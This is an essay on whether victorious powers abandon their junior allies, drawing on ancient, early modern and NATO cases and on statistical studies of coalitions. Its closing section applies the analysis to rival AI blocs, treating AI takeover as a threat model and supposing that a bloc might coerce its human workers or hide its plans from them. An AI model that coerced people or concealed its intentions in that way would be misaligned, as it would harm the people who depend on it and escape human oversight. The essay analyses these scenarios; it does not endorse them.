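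Athens did not keep Thebes safe from Sparta, whose troops seized the Theban citadel in 382. Theban exiles who had taken refuge in Athens recovered it about three years later, and Thebes crushed the Spartan army at Leuctra in 371. According to the philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Balance of Power*, the Athenians then sided with Sparta, claiming to act from generosity but really out of jealousy of the victors. If Sparta had spared Athens to restrain Thebes, it waited more than thirty years for the benefit, and by then Thebes had already broken Spartan power.

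Rome overruled a junior partner in much the same way in 197 BC, after defeating King Philip V of Macedon at Cynoscephalae. Cavalry from the Aetolian League, in central Greece, had saved the Roman advance guard from a rout in that battle. The Aetolians wanted Philip deposed, but the Roman commander, Flamininus, left him on his throne. He argued that Macedon shielded Greece from the Thracians and Gauls. He had also quarrelled with the Aetolians over plunder and did not want them to dominate Greece. The Aetolians later invited King Antiochus III of Syria to fight Rome, and they lost the war that followed.

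After beating Napoleon a second time in 1815, the victors had to decide how much territory to take from France. Prussia, the weakest of the four main allies, wanted large annexations, as did the Netherlands and some of the small German states. Russia opposed large annexations. Davis reports that Tsar Alexander expected that a still-dangerous France would keep Austria and Prussia from pursuing their own policies in central Europe. He wanted them to go on needing Russia and was not looking for a French alliance against them.

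This was one of several arguments for leniency. Lord Castlereagh, the British foreign secretary, thought that France would recover whatever the allies did, and that annexations would give it a cause for revenge. Austria also preferred a moderate peace, although it opened talks with Prussia to secure a share if the Prussians got their way. The allies might well have spared France without Alexander's argument, so the outcome is weak evidence of how well his reasoning worked.

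### Carthage and its neighbours

In the years before 149 BC, Scipio Nasica, a leading Roman senator, opposed destroying Carthage, which Cato the Elder called for at the end of every speech. Plutarch says that Nasica wanted fear of Carthage to curb the arrogance of the Roman people. According to Diodorus, Nasica also argued that this fear made the Romans govern their subjects fairly, and that without it they would fight one another at home and plunder their allies abroad.

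On that view, Carthage protected Rome's junior partners, although Nasica was mainly concerned about Rome itself. Both writers lived after Rome's civil wars had begun, so they or their sources may have attributed to Nasica a prediction he never made. In the ancient summary of Livy, he objects that Rome did not yet have a just cause for war.

Carthage was also a weak counterweight by then. Its treaty with Rome in 201 BC had left it only ten warships and barred it from making war without Roman permission. In 146 the Romans destroyed Carthage and sacked Corinth, which belonged to the Achaean League, Rome's old ally against Philip and Antiochus. The sack of Corinth looks like what Nasica had feared, although Rome had already deported many leading Achaeans in 167, when Carthage was still standing.

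Masinissa, the king of Numidia and Rome's main ally in Africa, weakened Carthage instead of preserving it as a counterweight to Rome. He kept seizing Carthaginian land until Carthage fought back, which gave Rome its pretext for war. Hume wrote that Masinissa and other kings who helped Rome "were forging their own chains", and that a treaty between Masinissa and Carthage would have kept the Romans out of Africa. That seems too hard on Masinissa, who gained a great deal from Carthage's weakness and whose family held on to a kingdom in Numidia for about a century after his death. Charette (2020), in *David Hume's Balancing Act*, also warns against treating Hume as an early spokesman for a universal, scientific theory of the balance of power.

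Hiero, the king of Syracuse in Sicily, was the only ruler in Roman history who seemed to Hume to understand the policy. He had been on Rome's side since 263 BC. After Carthage lost its first war with Rome in 241, its mercenaries revolted and nearly destroyed it. Hiero sent Carthage help, including grain, according to Mommsen's *The History of Rome*. Polybius, whom Hume quotes, says Hiero thought that Carthage had to survive if he was to keep both his lands and Rome's friendship, because without Carthage, Rome could do whatever it wanted.

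Hiero could help Carthage without breaking his word. Eckstein (1980), in *Unicum subsidium populi Romani*, argues that Hiero's treaty of 263 established peace and friendship with Rome, not a formal alliance, and that even the grain he sent to Roman armies in 262 and 250 was a voluntary gift. The Romans were also helping Carthage by returning prisoners, letting merchants supply the city and banning trade with the rebels. Hiero therefore took little risk, although Rome seized Sardinia from Carthage soon after the revolt ended.

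Hiero kept his kingdom until he died in 215, and Eckstein thinks its frontiers had not changed since 263. It is hard to know how much of this he owed to Carthage's survival, because Rome at first had limited aims in Sicily and made few demands on him, and he was a useful friend. When Hannibal's war began in 218, Hiero supported Rome with what Mommsen called "well-calculated fidelity". His grandson Hieronymus went over to Carthage, and the Romans captured Syracuse in 212.

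### Rhodes after the fall of Macedon

Rhodes, an island republic with a powerful navy, helped Rome against both Philip and Antiochus. Hume found it remarkable that ancient historians praised the Rhodians for their wisdom and never criticised them for helping Rome. In 188 BC Rome rewarded them with Lycia and much of Caria, on the mainland of Asia Minor. But Macedon was now the only strong kingdom near the Aegean that might still resist Rome.

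Rome went to war with Philip's son Perseus in 171. Rhodes was still officially a friend of Rome, but in 168 it sent envoys to propose a negotiated peace. The Senate heard them only after the Romans had destroyed Perseus's army at Pydna. It accused them of trying to save him.

Some Romans wanted to declare war on Rhodes. Cato, who later demanded the end of Carthage, spoke against it. He conceded that the Rhodians had probably not wanted Rome to defeat Perseus completely, because they feared coming under Rome's sole power once it had nobody left to fear. But he argued that Rome should not punish them for a wish when they had given Perseus no help. This is an unusually clear account of the counterweight strategy, but it is a Roman's guess at the Rhodians' motives. Rhodes was a trading state and had other reasons to want the war to stop, and some Rhodians openly favoured Perseus.

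In 167 the Senate declared Lycia and Caria free. It also ordered Rhodes to withdraw its garrisons from two Carian cities, Caunus and Stratonicea, and gave the island of Delos to Athens as a duty-free port. Rhodian envoys later complained that their harbour revenue had fallen from a million drachmas to 150,000. When Rhodes asked for a formal alliance, the Senate at first refused.

Rome's goodwill toward Rhodes had begun to fade before 167. About ten years earlier, the Senate had told the Lycians that Rhodes had received them as friends, not as a gift. But Rome's treatment of Eumenes of Pergamon, the other main beneficiary of the settlement of 188, suggests that suspicion of disloyalty mattered in 167. He too was suspected of dealing with Perseus, and when he set out for Rome, the Senate decreed that no king could visit, which encouraged the Gauls who were threatening his kingdom. Cotys, a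 Thracian king, had fought for Perseus, yet the Romans returned his captured son because they hoped to win him over. Macedon's fall made it safe for Rome to punish Rhodes, which had no other strong patron to turn to, but Rhodes's attempt to mediate gave Rome the excuse.

### When the strategy can work

Hiero is the only junior partner in these cases who clearly chose to preserve a counterweight, though Rhodes probably tried to. In 404 and 197 BC the leading power spared the enemy against its juniors' wishes, and in 1815 Prussia and the Netherlands wanted to weaken France further. Most juniors cannot decide when a war stops. Hiero could help Carthage because Carthage needed food and its war with Rome was already over. Rhodes acted while the Romans were still fighting, and only they could call off their army. A junior therefore has a better chance of preserving an enemy after a peace than of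 stopping its ally before it wins.

The defeated enemy also has to be free of the leading ally's control. Athens became useful to Thebes only after the democrats had recovered the city from the Thirty. France was independent enough to sign the secret treaty of January 1815 with Britain and Austria less than a year after its defeat.

Distance also affects which allies benefit from sparing an enemy. A dangerous France suited Alexander, whose empire lay far to the east, much better than it suited France's neighbours. Napoleon returned from Elba in March 1815 and invaded the Netherlands that June, where Dutch and Prussian soldiers helped to stop him at Waterloo. Carthage also recovered, and Hannibal took the next war into Italy. A leading ally may therefore have good reasons for refusing to spare an enemy.

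The junior partner must also avoid looking disloyal. Hiero helped Carthage when Rome was also helping it, but Rhodes tried to save a king whom Rome was about to defeat. If Rhodes had given Rome less help earlier, against Philip and Antiochus, it might have preserved stronger counterweights, but it would probably not have gained the territory it won in 188.

Even an independent and distant enemy will not protect a junior partner if the leading ally would rather have that enemy as its partner. Pleistarchus lost Cilicia after the battle of Ipsus because Seleucus wanted the help of Demetrius, whom the two allies had just defeated. The victors of 1815 admitted France to their alliance in 1818, so any of them could then seek from France the support it had once needed from a smaller ally.

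## Junior allies who did well after victory

A victor that wants a partner in its next quarrel may choose a small ally as readily as an old enemy. Piedmont-Sardinia, a kingdom made up of north-western Italy and the island of Sardinia, joined Britain and France in the Crimean War in 1855. Davis says it sent 15,000 men, though other counts go as high as 18,000. By 1861 its king ruled most of Italy.

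### From the Crimea to the Kingdom of Italy

Sardinia received no land at the peace congress of 1856, but its prime minister, Count Cavour, got a seat beside the great powers and a chance to complain about Austria's hold on Italy. Anyone judging the result a year later would probably have counted Sardinia among the poorly rewarded allies.

In July 1858 the French emperor, Napoleon III, secretly met Cavour and agreed to help him drive Austria out of northern Italy in return for Savoy and Nice. France sent 128,000 men to the war of 1859 and Sardinia sent 56,000. After eleven weeks Napoleon III made peace on his own. Sardinia gained most of Lombardy, but Austria kept Venetia, which the emperor had promised to Cavour, and Cavour resigned.

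Sardinia then made up much of the loss itself. In March 1860 it annexed Tuscany and several smaller states after votes there, and gave France Savoy and Nice in return for its consent. That year Giuseppe Garibaldi landed in Sicily with about a thousand volunteers and overthrew the kingdom that ruled southern Italy. Victor Emmanuel II of Sardinia became king of Italy in March 1861.

Sardinia got its first territorial reward three years after the Crimean peace, and had to fight another war and give up two provinces for it. The Crimean expedition probably helped by bringing Cavour into contact with the French, but Napoleon III already wanted to weaken Austria and had few other possible partners in Italy. Sardinia prospered because France had a new use for it. This contradicts the claim that victors drop their junior partners, but not the reasoning behind that claim.

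### Western Europe after 1945

American generosity to western Europe began only some time after the victory. President Truman ended Lend-Lease, which had supplied America's allies during the war, within days of Japan's surrender in August 1945. Britain was close to bankruptcy and had to borrow $3.75 billion from the United States at 2 per cent interest, on condition that it made the pound freely convertible into dollars. In 1946 Congress stopped the sharing of nuclear secrets, even though British scientists had helped to build the atomic bomb. Roosevelt had agreed with Churchill in 1944 that the two countries would keep working together after the war, but most legislators did not know about that agreement.

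Policy changed as relations with the Soviet Union broke down. Between 1948 and 1952 the United States gave western Europe about $13 billion under the Marshall Plan, mostly in grants. Britain received roughly $3.2 billion and France $2.7 billion. In April 1949 the United States, Canada and ten European states signed the North Atlantic Treaty. Article 5 treats an attack on one member as an attack on all, but lets each member decide what action to take.

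Italy and West Germany, which had been enemies in the war, received about $1.5 billion and $1.4 billion in Marshall Plan aid. Each got more than the Netherlands or Norway, which had been allies. The Americans gave the money where they saw economic need and a danger of communism, not as a reward for wartime loyalty.

The new rival appeared so soon that we cannot tell from the later 1940s whether the United States would have restrained itself without one. The two years before the Marshall Plan offer a small clue. The United States then drove a hard bargain with Britain, its closest junior partner, and broke at least one promise to it. But it also lent Britain money on better terms than a bank would have offered, and it did not try to take over any of the western European countries its troops had liberated.

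### NATO without the Soviet Union

The end of the Soviet Union in December 1991 is a better test, because NATO had lost its enemy and Russia was at first too weak to replace it. Davis quotes two theorists of power politics, Kenneth Waltz, who called NATO "a disappearing thing", and John Mearsheimer, who expected western European states to start fearing one another again. Instead, NATO grew from 16 members to 32 by 2024. The United States cut its forces in Europe from more than 300,000 troops to about 100,000 by the mid-1990s but kept its guarantee. Until Russia seized Crimea in 2014, the junior members had more than twenty years of American protection without a strong common enemy.

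That protection cost the United States fairly little while nobody was threatening Europe. The allies were also useful elsewhere. They invoked Article 5 on America's behalf after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the only time it has been invoked, and many of them sent soldiers to Afghanistan.

By 2026 the relationship was under severe strain. In February, AP's *US allies at NATO focus on Europe* (2026) reported that American arms and money for Ukraine had stopped, so European governments and Canada had to buy any American weapons they wanted to donate. Noury's *Rubio ratchets up pressure on NATO at key summit* (2026) reported that in May Secretary of State Marco Rubio cast doubt on NATO's relevance because important allies had declined to back the American campaign against Iran. In June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth opened a six-month review of American forces in Europe, according to AP's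 *Hegseth’s Brussels broadside* (2026).

The members still met in Ankara that July and called their commitment to Article 5 "ironclad". According to NATO's *The Ankara Summit Declaration*, the European members and Canada increased core defence spending by more than $139 billion in 2025, and the members promised Ukraine €70 billion in military support for 2026. Gisclon (2026), in *Assessing Ankara*, judged the summit a success "at least for now".

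In November, The Straits Times' *Pentagon eyes smaller troop cuts across Europe in reversal* (2026) reported that allies had feared losing as many as 25,000 of roughly 80,000 American troops but now expected to lose about 5,000. Its unnamed sources said the expected cut had shrunk because Washington was pleased that the allies were spending more and because the Pentagon had realised how much its war against Iran depended on European bases. The allies expect a final decision after the New Year, according to Fakti.bg's *US postpones decision on its troops in Europe until 2027*.

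The guarantee itself is harder to assess. On 2 December a reporter asked President Trump whether he was committed to defending NATO under Article 5. According to the Estonian broadcaster ERR's *Trump hoidus NATO kaitsekohustuse kinnitamisest* (2026), he answered that the allies knew what had to happen, then turned to how much they spend. Three days earlier, the Polish president's office had said that Trump confirmed the commitment in a telephone call. Rubio, who had doubted NATO's relevance in May, now said in Brussels that it was stronger than ever. Euronews' *Rubio meets NATO ministers amid deepening divisions over Russia* (2026) reports that the allies were divided over a Polish request to shoot down Russian missiles before they reached NATO airspace.

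In some ways the European members resemble Butterworth's fourth player, who pays the others to keep his place in the coalition. They are spending more, buying American weapons and making their bases available. This may not count as underpaying a junior partner, since for decades many of them spent much less on defence than the United States and relied on it for protection.

Denmark had more to lose, because Trump had repeatedly threatened to annex Greenland, a self-governing part of the Danish kingdom (Sutherland, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*, 2026). On 22 September the United States, Denmark and Greenland signed an agreement that reaffirms Danish sovereignty. According to CBS News' *Trump signs Greenland deal giving U.S. broad military authority on the island*, the United States may enlarge its existing base and establish two more, but needs the other parties' approval for any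 further sites. The agreement has no end date and would still apply if Greenland became independent. Trump said it gave the United States "permanent control over security" on the island. Denmark kept its territory, but it had to negotiate under a threat from the country that guaranteed its defence.

### Tlaxcala under Spanish rule

Tlaxcala was a small confederation in central Mexico that the Aztec Empire had surrounded by 1519. Its people first fought Hernán Cortés and then joined him. In July 1520 they sheltered his army after the Aztecs drove it out of their capital, Tenochtitlan. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) estimates that Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native allies when he took the city the next year. Many of those allies were Tlaxcalans.

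Tlaxcala, one of the native allies of the Spanish in the conquest of Mexico, kept a special status until Mexico became independent in 1821. The Spanish Crown kept it out of the encomienda, the system that gave individual Spaniards the labour and tribute of native communities. In 1535 Charles V made it a city, granted it a coat of arms and promised never to hand it over to a private lord. Tlaxcalans ran their own city council. In the new republic Tlaxcala stayed separate from its larger neighbour Puebla, and it later became a state. Kokotajlo, who treats the conquest as a precedent for an AI takeover and says he is no historian, writes that the Spanish later betrayed their native allies in violation of treaties, which is too simple an account of what happened to Tlaxcala.

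In 1591 about 400 Tlaxcalan families agreed to settle on Spain's northern frontier. In return the Crown exempted them from tribute and let them ride horses and carry arms, rights it denied to most native people. One of their towns, San Esteban, stood beside the Spanish town of Saltillo and governed itself until 1834.

The Crown was less reliable about money and labour. Tlaxcalans believed their service had earned them freedom from tribute, but officials still collected maize from them every year and made them supply workers to build Puebla. Friars destroyed their temples, and Spanish ranchers moved onto their land. The Tlaxcalans also lost the independence they had defended against the Aztecs.

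Disease did the Tlaxcalans the most harm. Tlaxcala may have had 300,000 people in 1519, and repeated epidemics killed most of the population within about a century. Smallpox reached central Mexico in 1520, before the victory, and killed both the Spaniards' allies and their enemies, so these deaths are not evidence that Spain discarded a partner. But they left the Tlaxcalans with far fewer people to defend their privileges.

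Like the Oneida, the Tlaxcalans did better than most of their defeated neighbours but much worse than they had hoped. The main difference is that the central promise to Tlaxcala held longer, for nearly three centuries. This may be partly because the Crown did not want its own colonists to become too powerful, which gave it a reason to protect a loyal native city from them.

### Why the victors held back

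The political scientist G. John Ikenberry argues in *After Victory* (2001) that the winner of a major war has a lot of power but cannot expect to keep all of it. If it exploits that power fully, weaker states will resist or look for another patron. It may do better to limit its own freedom through joint institutions, in exchange for a postwar order that the others will support even after it declines. Ikenberry thinks democracies can make such limits most credible, because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby the decision-makers. Democracies also find it hard to change course quickly after ratifying a treaty.

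NATO after 1991 fits this argument well. In 2026, the Pentagon still could not cut American forces in Europe below 76,000 without consulting the allies and studying the risks, because of a law Congress had passed the year before. But in 1946 Congress ended nuclear cooperation with Britain and took benefits away from Filipino veterans, and after the First World War the Senate helped to leave France without the guarantee it had been promised. Elected legislators answer to their own voters, who may not care about a promise to foreigners. Charles V did not answer to voters, yet he and his successors kept their main promise to Tlaxcala.

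Access to decision-makers seems to have mattered more than democracy alone. Tlaxcalan nobles travelled to Spain to petition the king before he issued the grant of 1535. In the middle of the century, their council commissioned the *Lienzo de Tlaxcala*, a painted cloth showing their part in the conquest in 87 scenes, and sent a copy to the king to support their claim to further rights. Western European governments had embassies in Washington and seats on NATO's committees, while the Filipinos had only one non-voting delegate in Congress.

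Celeste Wallander and Robert Keohane explain NATO's survival differently. In Davis's summary, some alliances only combine their members' strength against a particular threat, while others also manage dangers such as conflict between members. The second kind is hard to create but easy to maintain, so its members may keep it after the original threat has gone. Lord Ismay, NATO's first secretary-general, reputedly said that its purpose was to keep the Americans in, the Russians out and the Germans down, and the Soviet collapse dealt with only the second of these tasks.

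Davis warns that the victors of earlier wars built most of their institutions after winning, so those institutions cannot explain why the victors initially stayed together. NATO is a fairer test because its institutions already existed in 1991, but it is only one case. The theory also explains only why an organisation survives, not how it treats its weaker members. NATO's committees did not stop its strongest member from threatening Denmark, and neither Sardinia nor Tlaxcala belonged to a similar organisation.

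A new common enemy explains the Marshall Plan and French help against Austria. It also explains some of Spain's later concessions, because the families who moved in 1591 went to a frontier where Spain had been fighting native peoples for decades. It explains the years from 1991 to 2014 poorly, unless fear that Russia might recover was enough. The patron may also worry much less than the junior partner about the same enemy. American officials in 2026 still described Russia as a danger, but wanted Europeans to provide most of the conventional forces against it.

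Davis puts more weight on shared values, which he thinks keep mistrust between allies from ending in a break. He cites research that credits history and affinity with helping the Anglo-American alliance survive the Suez crisis of 1956, when the United States used financial pressure to make Britain withdraw from Egypt. Shared values cannot explain the other two cases. Napoleon III was an authoritarian ruler and Sardinia had a parliament, while the Spanish and the Tlaxcalans had almost nothing in common when they became allies. In June 2026 Hegseth rebuked NATO members over gender and migration as well as defence, but the planned troop cuts shrank, for reasons that had little to do with values.

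Those reasons, money and bases, suggest that the allies' continuing usefulness matters a great deal. It was also a motive after 1945, because American exporters needed European customers who could pay. But usefulness may only persuade a victor to keep a junior ally, not to reward it well. Spain valued Tlaxcalan maize and labour, so officials kept demanding them.

### What a junior could do for itself

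| Condition that protected a junior | Who could bring it about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The victor had a new use for it | Partly the junior, by offering troops, bases or money | Sardinia in 1859 |
| It could reach the people who decided | The junior had to ask, and the victor had to listen | Tlaxcala's envoys to Spain |
| It took or held territory itself | The junior, if no stronger ally objected | Sardinia in central Italy |
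| The victor's own laws slowed a change of policy | The victor | American troop levels in Europe |
| A new enemy threatened both of them | Mostly the enemy | Western Europe in the late 1940s |
| They shared values or a joint institution | Both, over many years | NATO after 1991 |
| No stronger ally wanted what it had | Mostly the stronger allies | Romania and Serbia in 1919 |

The junior allies in these cases worked hard at the first three. Cavour offered soldiers and provinces, the Tlaxcalans petitioned for decades, and European governments raised their defence budgets. These efforts depended on the victor gaining something by agreeing. Cavour's offer, for example, would have been worth little if Napoleon III had wanted good relations with Austria.

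The last condition may be the hardest for a junior ally to influence. Denmark was a democracy and a founding member of NATO, and it lost more than forty soldiers fighting beside the Americans in Afghanistan. The United States already had a base in Greenland and could have asked for more. Trump threatened to take the island anyway because he wanted to own it.

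## Counts of what happened to war-winning coalitions

Case histories cannot show how often victors betray their junior partners, because writers say much more about allies who fall out than about junior partners who get roughly what they expected. Trump's threats against Greenland made news around the world, for example, but newspapers don't report when allies leave a small country such as Belgium alone. Suppose 100 junior partners end up on winning sides and their allies betray ten of them. If historians record eight of the ten betrayals but only nine of the other ninety cases, a reader will find eight betrayals in seventeen cases and conclude that victors betray nearly half of their junior partners.

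Estimating a rate requires listing every case that meets a definition, whatever its outcome. Acemoglu and colleagues did this for deaths in the Politburo, but that was a single committee. Davis covers five victories but leaves out small allies. Other political scientists have counted coalitions and alliances from a period of nearly two centuries.

### Twelve coalitions out of 26

Julianne Phillips and Scott Wolford did the most relevant count in *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* (2021). In 12 of the 26 winning coalitions since 1815 (46 per cent), members later fought each other. Wolford also published a study of shared victory in 2017.

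Phillips and Wolford explain why some coalitions last by combining the commitment problem with the danger from the defeated side. Suppose two victors, A and B, divide territory worth 100 equally. They are evenly matched today, and each would lose 5 by fighting, whoever wins. In a few years A will have an 80 per cent chance of beating B. A war would then be worth 75 to A, more than the 50 it holds, and only 15 to B, so A could force B to accept 15. B therefore attacks now, while a war is still worth 45 to it.

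Now suppose that if the victors fight each other, the defeated enemy has a 40 per cent chance of taking the territory back from whoever wins. A later war would be worth only 43 to A, so A prefers to keep its 50. B can therefore trust A and has no reason to attack early. With these numbers, the victors stay at peace if the enemy's chance of recovering the territory is at least about 31 per cent.

Phillips and Wolford found the same pattern in statistical models of when former partners went to war. Shifts in power within a coalition were associated with a higher probability of war between its members, but only when the defeated side was not too powerful. This partly supports Riker, since a total victory removes the danger that holds the winners together. But in their account, the victors may remain at peace even with no enemy left if the balance of power between them stays steady.

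A junior partner may also get a better deal if an enemy survives. *Collective Deterrence* (Wolford, Landry and Galambos, 2026) models a great power and its partners defending a settlement against a challenger. In the model, the more the great power would gain from fighting, the better the coalition deters the challenger, and the more the partners leave the effort to the great power, contributing less than their share.

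Twenty-six cases are too few to estimate the rate precisely. If we treat them as a sample of the coalitions that might form, the true rate could plausibly be between about 29 and 65 per cent. Even that range is probably too narrow, because the cases are not independent. The same great powers fought in several of these coalitions.

The rate also depends on how many years after the victory are counted. No two of the great powers that won in 1918 fought each other within four years, but Italy went to war with Britain and France in 1940, and Japan attacked American and British territory in 1941. Resentment over the peace of 1919 may have contributed to Italy's decision. Japan's attack had much more to do with its war in China and the American oil embargo than with any quarrel over the spoils of 1918.

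### The Balkan League

In October 1912 the Balkan League (Bulgaria, Serbia, Greece and Montenegro) went to war with the Ottoman Empire and drove it out of nearly all its European territory. In a secret treaty that March, Serbia had agreed that Bulgaria would get a large part of Macedonia and that Russia would arbitrate over a disputed zone. But the Bulgarian army fought mainly in Thrace, towards Constantinople, while Serbian and Greek troops occupied Macedonia. The great powers then made Serbia give up its conquests in northern Albania, and Serbia refused to hand over land in Macedonia as well.

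Greece and Serbia signed a secret alliance against Bulgaria on 1 June 1913, two days after the peace treaty with the Ottomans. Russia offered to arbitrate, but Bulgaria attached so many conditions that Russia gave up and renounced its own alliance with Bulgaria. On 29 June Bulgaria attacked Serbia and Greece. It had about 500,000 soldiers, slightly more than its three former allies combined, and its assistant commander-in-chief expected to win before anyone else dared to intervene. But Romania and the Ottoman Empire both intervened, and Bulgaria lost the war within six weeks. It lost most of the land it had claimed in Macedonia and had to give southern Dobruja to Romania and the city of Adrianople to the Ottomans.

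Phillips and Wolford's argument fits this war fairly well. The Ottomans were too weak to frighten the victors into staying together, although they could retake a city once the victors were fighting each other. Riker's ranking of three-member contests also fits, because the two middling allies combined against the largest.

The Second Balkan War, however, suggests that junior partners can do well. Serbia and Greece held land that Bulgaria, the strongest member of the coalition, wanted, and Bulgaria lost the most when it tried to take that land by force. Montenegro, by far the weakest of the four, was on the winning side in both wars and gained territory in what is now Kosovo. A count of coalitions whose members later fought each other would still have to include the Balkan League.

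### Strong and weak pairs

Counting pairs of allies makes it possible to separate strong allies from weak ones. Harvey Starr's *Coalitions and Future War* (1975) compared pairs of states that had fought on the same side with pairs that had fought each other and pairs that had stayed out. Starr expected shared fighting to make later friendship more likely, and past partnership was the strongest influence in his results. Of 624 pairs of partners, only 13.5 per cent later fought on opposite sides in a war. Among former partners that both took part in a later war, the share was 28.3 per cent.

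Pairs of major powers were much more likely to become enemies. Of the 84 such pairs, 36 per cent did, compared with about 54 of the other 540 pairs, or 10 per cent. Some of those other pairs were two small states rather than a large state and a small one, so 10 per cent is only a rough guide to how often a junior partner fights its patron. Starr also counted partners in war whether or not they had won.

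His low figure is compatible with Phillips and Wolford's high one, because a coalition counts among the 12 if any two of its members fought. A coalition of four has six pairs. If each pair had an independent 13.5 per cent chance of fighting, at least one pair would fight in about 58 per cent of such coalitions. In reality the chances are linked, since a single war can set several former partners against one another, as it did in 1913.

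Shedding could have been common even though Starr's numbers seem reassuring for small allies, because a junior partner with little chance of winning a fight will usually give way. In the earlier example, the junior accepted 5 units instead of the promised 25. Italy did not attack Britain or France in 1919, and the Filipino veterans could hardly have fought the United States over their benefits. We would therefore expect few wars between victors and their weakest allies even if the victors regularly gave them less than promised.

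### How alliances end

Allies can also part without a war. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006), a manuscript later published as *Terminating Alliances*, records how 304 alliances between two states ended. The alliances were signed from 1816 to 1989. The paper counts an alliance as violated if a member broke a major provision or pulled out before the agreed end, and as renegotiated if the members replaced their main military obligations with different ones.

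The final column below gives ways in which each ending could go badly for a junior partner.

| Ending | Alliances | Average length | What might have happened to a junior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation | 105 | 8.8 years | Its ally annexed it, as Germany did Austria in 1938 |
| Renegotiation | 75 | 14.3 years | It accepted weaker protection |
| Fulfilment | 47 | 7.9 years | Its ally no longer needed it and let the treaty expire |
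| Loss of independence to an outsider | 33 | 11.2 years | Its ally could not save it, as with Poland in 1939 |
| Still in force in 2001, or replaced on the same main terms | 44 | – | It kept the treaty but received little else |

About a third of the alliances ended because a member violated the terms, often enough to worry a small state. But alliances between a major and a minor power were 59 per cent less likely to end that way in any given year than alliances between states of similar rank. One explanation, which Leeds and Savun take from the political scientist James Morrow, is that the major power provides security and the minor one supports it on other issues in return. The major power would lose that support if it broke the agreement. In the earlier calculation, too, a victor keeps its promise because it still wants the junior's help. Agreements that also covered non-military matters,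 such as trade, were 62 per cent less likely to end in violation. This fits the same explanation, although it may just be that friendlier states sign broader treaties.

Changes after the signing made an early end more likely. When either member's share of world power had moved by more than 10 per cent, the yearly risk that the allies would break or renegotiate their treaty rose by 88 per cent. When the outside threat to either member had fallen by more than 30 per cent, the risk rose by 62 per cent, but this second result loses statistical significance with a different cut-off for the fall in threat.

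A change in power raised the risk of violation about two and a half times. A falling threat had no clear effect on violation by itself, and the evidence that it led to renegotiation was only slightly stronger. This weakly suggests that allies renegotiate their agreement rather than violate it when the threat falls. A junior partner may still get worse terms, because it has less bargaining power.

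Leeds and Savun did not record who was to blame for a violation, because each side usually accuses the other. Their figures therefore don't show whether a small state abandoned its patron or the patron abandoned it. They also left out alliances with more than two members, which excludes many of the coalitions that win large wars. Finally, they left out any alliance with a member missing from the standard list of states, which would exclude those of the Oneida and the Syrian Democratic Forces.

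A treaty's official end date can miss much of what happens to an ally. Leeds and Savun date the end of Poland's alliance with Britain to 1939, when Germany conquered Poland. This leaves out what happened to Poland at Tehran, Yalta and Potsdam, and Britain's decision in 1945 to stop recognising its government, so Poland appears only as a victim of Germany.

*Alliance Reliability in Times of War* (2003) reports a well-known and more encouraging figure, that states fulfil their alliance commitments in war about 75 per cent of the time. But this covers only wartime commitments, and the junior partner's problem usually comes later. An ally may keep its promise to fight, because it wants to beat the same enemy, and then break its promise about the spoils.

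### A count of junior partners

A direct test would follow each junior partner rather than each coalition or treaty. Researchers would list every coalition that won a war in a given period and its clearly weaker members, including armed groups and peoples without a recognised state. For each junior, they would record what its partners had promised, how much it had contributed, and which of its needs or threats its partners had to take seriously before victory. They would then judge whether victory had ended the strong partner's need for it. Ideally, the people making that judgement would not know how the junior had fared.

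The researchers would measure how much of what the junior was promised it actually received, and any territory or self-government it lost. Starr's earlier book, *War Coalitions* (1972), was about how payoffs and losses were divided. It would help to measure the outcome after one, five and twenty years, because it can change. Sardinia looked badly rewarded in 1857, and the Oneida still had a large reservation in 1789. The researchers would also need to record who took what the junior lost. A junior could lose territory to New York State, a foreign enemy or a fellow victor, and its partners would be responsible in only some of those cases.

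To find out whether victory made the difference, researchers would compare these juniors with similar states that stayed neutral or fought for the losers, and with juniors whose coalitions won only limited victories. If juniors lost more after total victories than after limited ones, and more often when their partners no longer needed them, that would support the claim about shedding. If weak neutral neighbors lost just as much, the juniors' losses were probably due more to their weakness than to the end of the war.

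## What humans would be worth to rival AI blocs, during and after the rivalry

A strong partner may stop needing a weak one because their side has won or because the strong partner has found a substitute. The United States, for example, dropped the Syrian Democratic Forces once the new government in Damascus could take over the fight against Islamic State. For people allied with an AI bloc, the most likely substitute is automation, which could arrive before either bloc has won.

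Suppose human technicians keep an AI bloc's power stations running, and the bloc would lose 50 units a year without them. If they went to work for the rival instead, the bloc would lose another 30, so it would pay them up to 80 a year to stay. Once the rivalry ends, they have no rival to join, and their work is worth 50 to the bloc. They can bargain for a share of that only by threatening to stop, and the bloc may be able to force them to continue.

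Now suppose that the rivalry continues, but machines can do the technicians' job at a slightly higher cost. Losing the technicians would cost the bloc only 5 units. The rival could use similar machines and would gain little by hiring them, so their defection might cost the bloc another 3. The most the bloc would pay them falls from 80 to 8, although the rivalry is as intense as before. Preserving the rival as a counterweight would not restore their pay, because neither side needs them much.

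### What people could offer

The table shows how the end of the rivalry would affect each human contribution if machines could not yet replace it.

| Contribution | During the rivalry | After one bloc wins | After a treaty or merger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical labour and upkeep | Both blocs need it and may compete for workers | The winner needs it but has no competitor | The blocs can stop competing for workers |
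| Research and judgement | Each bloc wants to improve faster than the other | The winner needs it less urgently | The blocs can pool their research |
| Legal ownership and political consent | Both need permits, contracts and public support | It matters if the winner still relies on human institutions | It matters if the blocs use human law between themselves |
| Armed force and territory | People can help to attack or defend data centres | The land keeps its value, but its owners are easier to remove | The blocs can divide the land |
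| Acting as a neutral go-between | Blocs that distrust each other may want one | No value | A treaty may need monitors, but a merged bloc does not |
| Being valued for our own sake | Depends on each bloc's goals | Depends on which bloc won | A bloc that cares can ask for protection for people |

People would probably stay useful longest in physical work. AI systems depend on power stations, cooling equipment and chip factories, which people build and repair. The most advanced chips come mainly from factories in Taiwan that use machines from a single Dutch company, so a fairly small number of workers could slow either bloc down. The winner would still need this work, but that might not help the workers much. Spain valued Tlaxcalan labour, so its officials demanded more of it.

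Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Will AI find us useful to keep around?* that people would just slow down a superintelligence that was building a power plant. That may well be true of a system that already has capable robots. A bloc without such robots would have to keep its human workers until it had built replacements, and would have good reason to hide its plans from them in the meantime.

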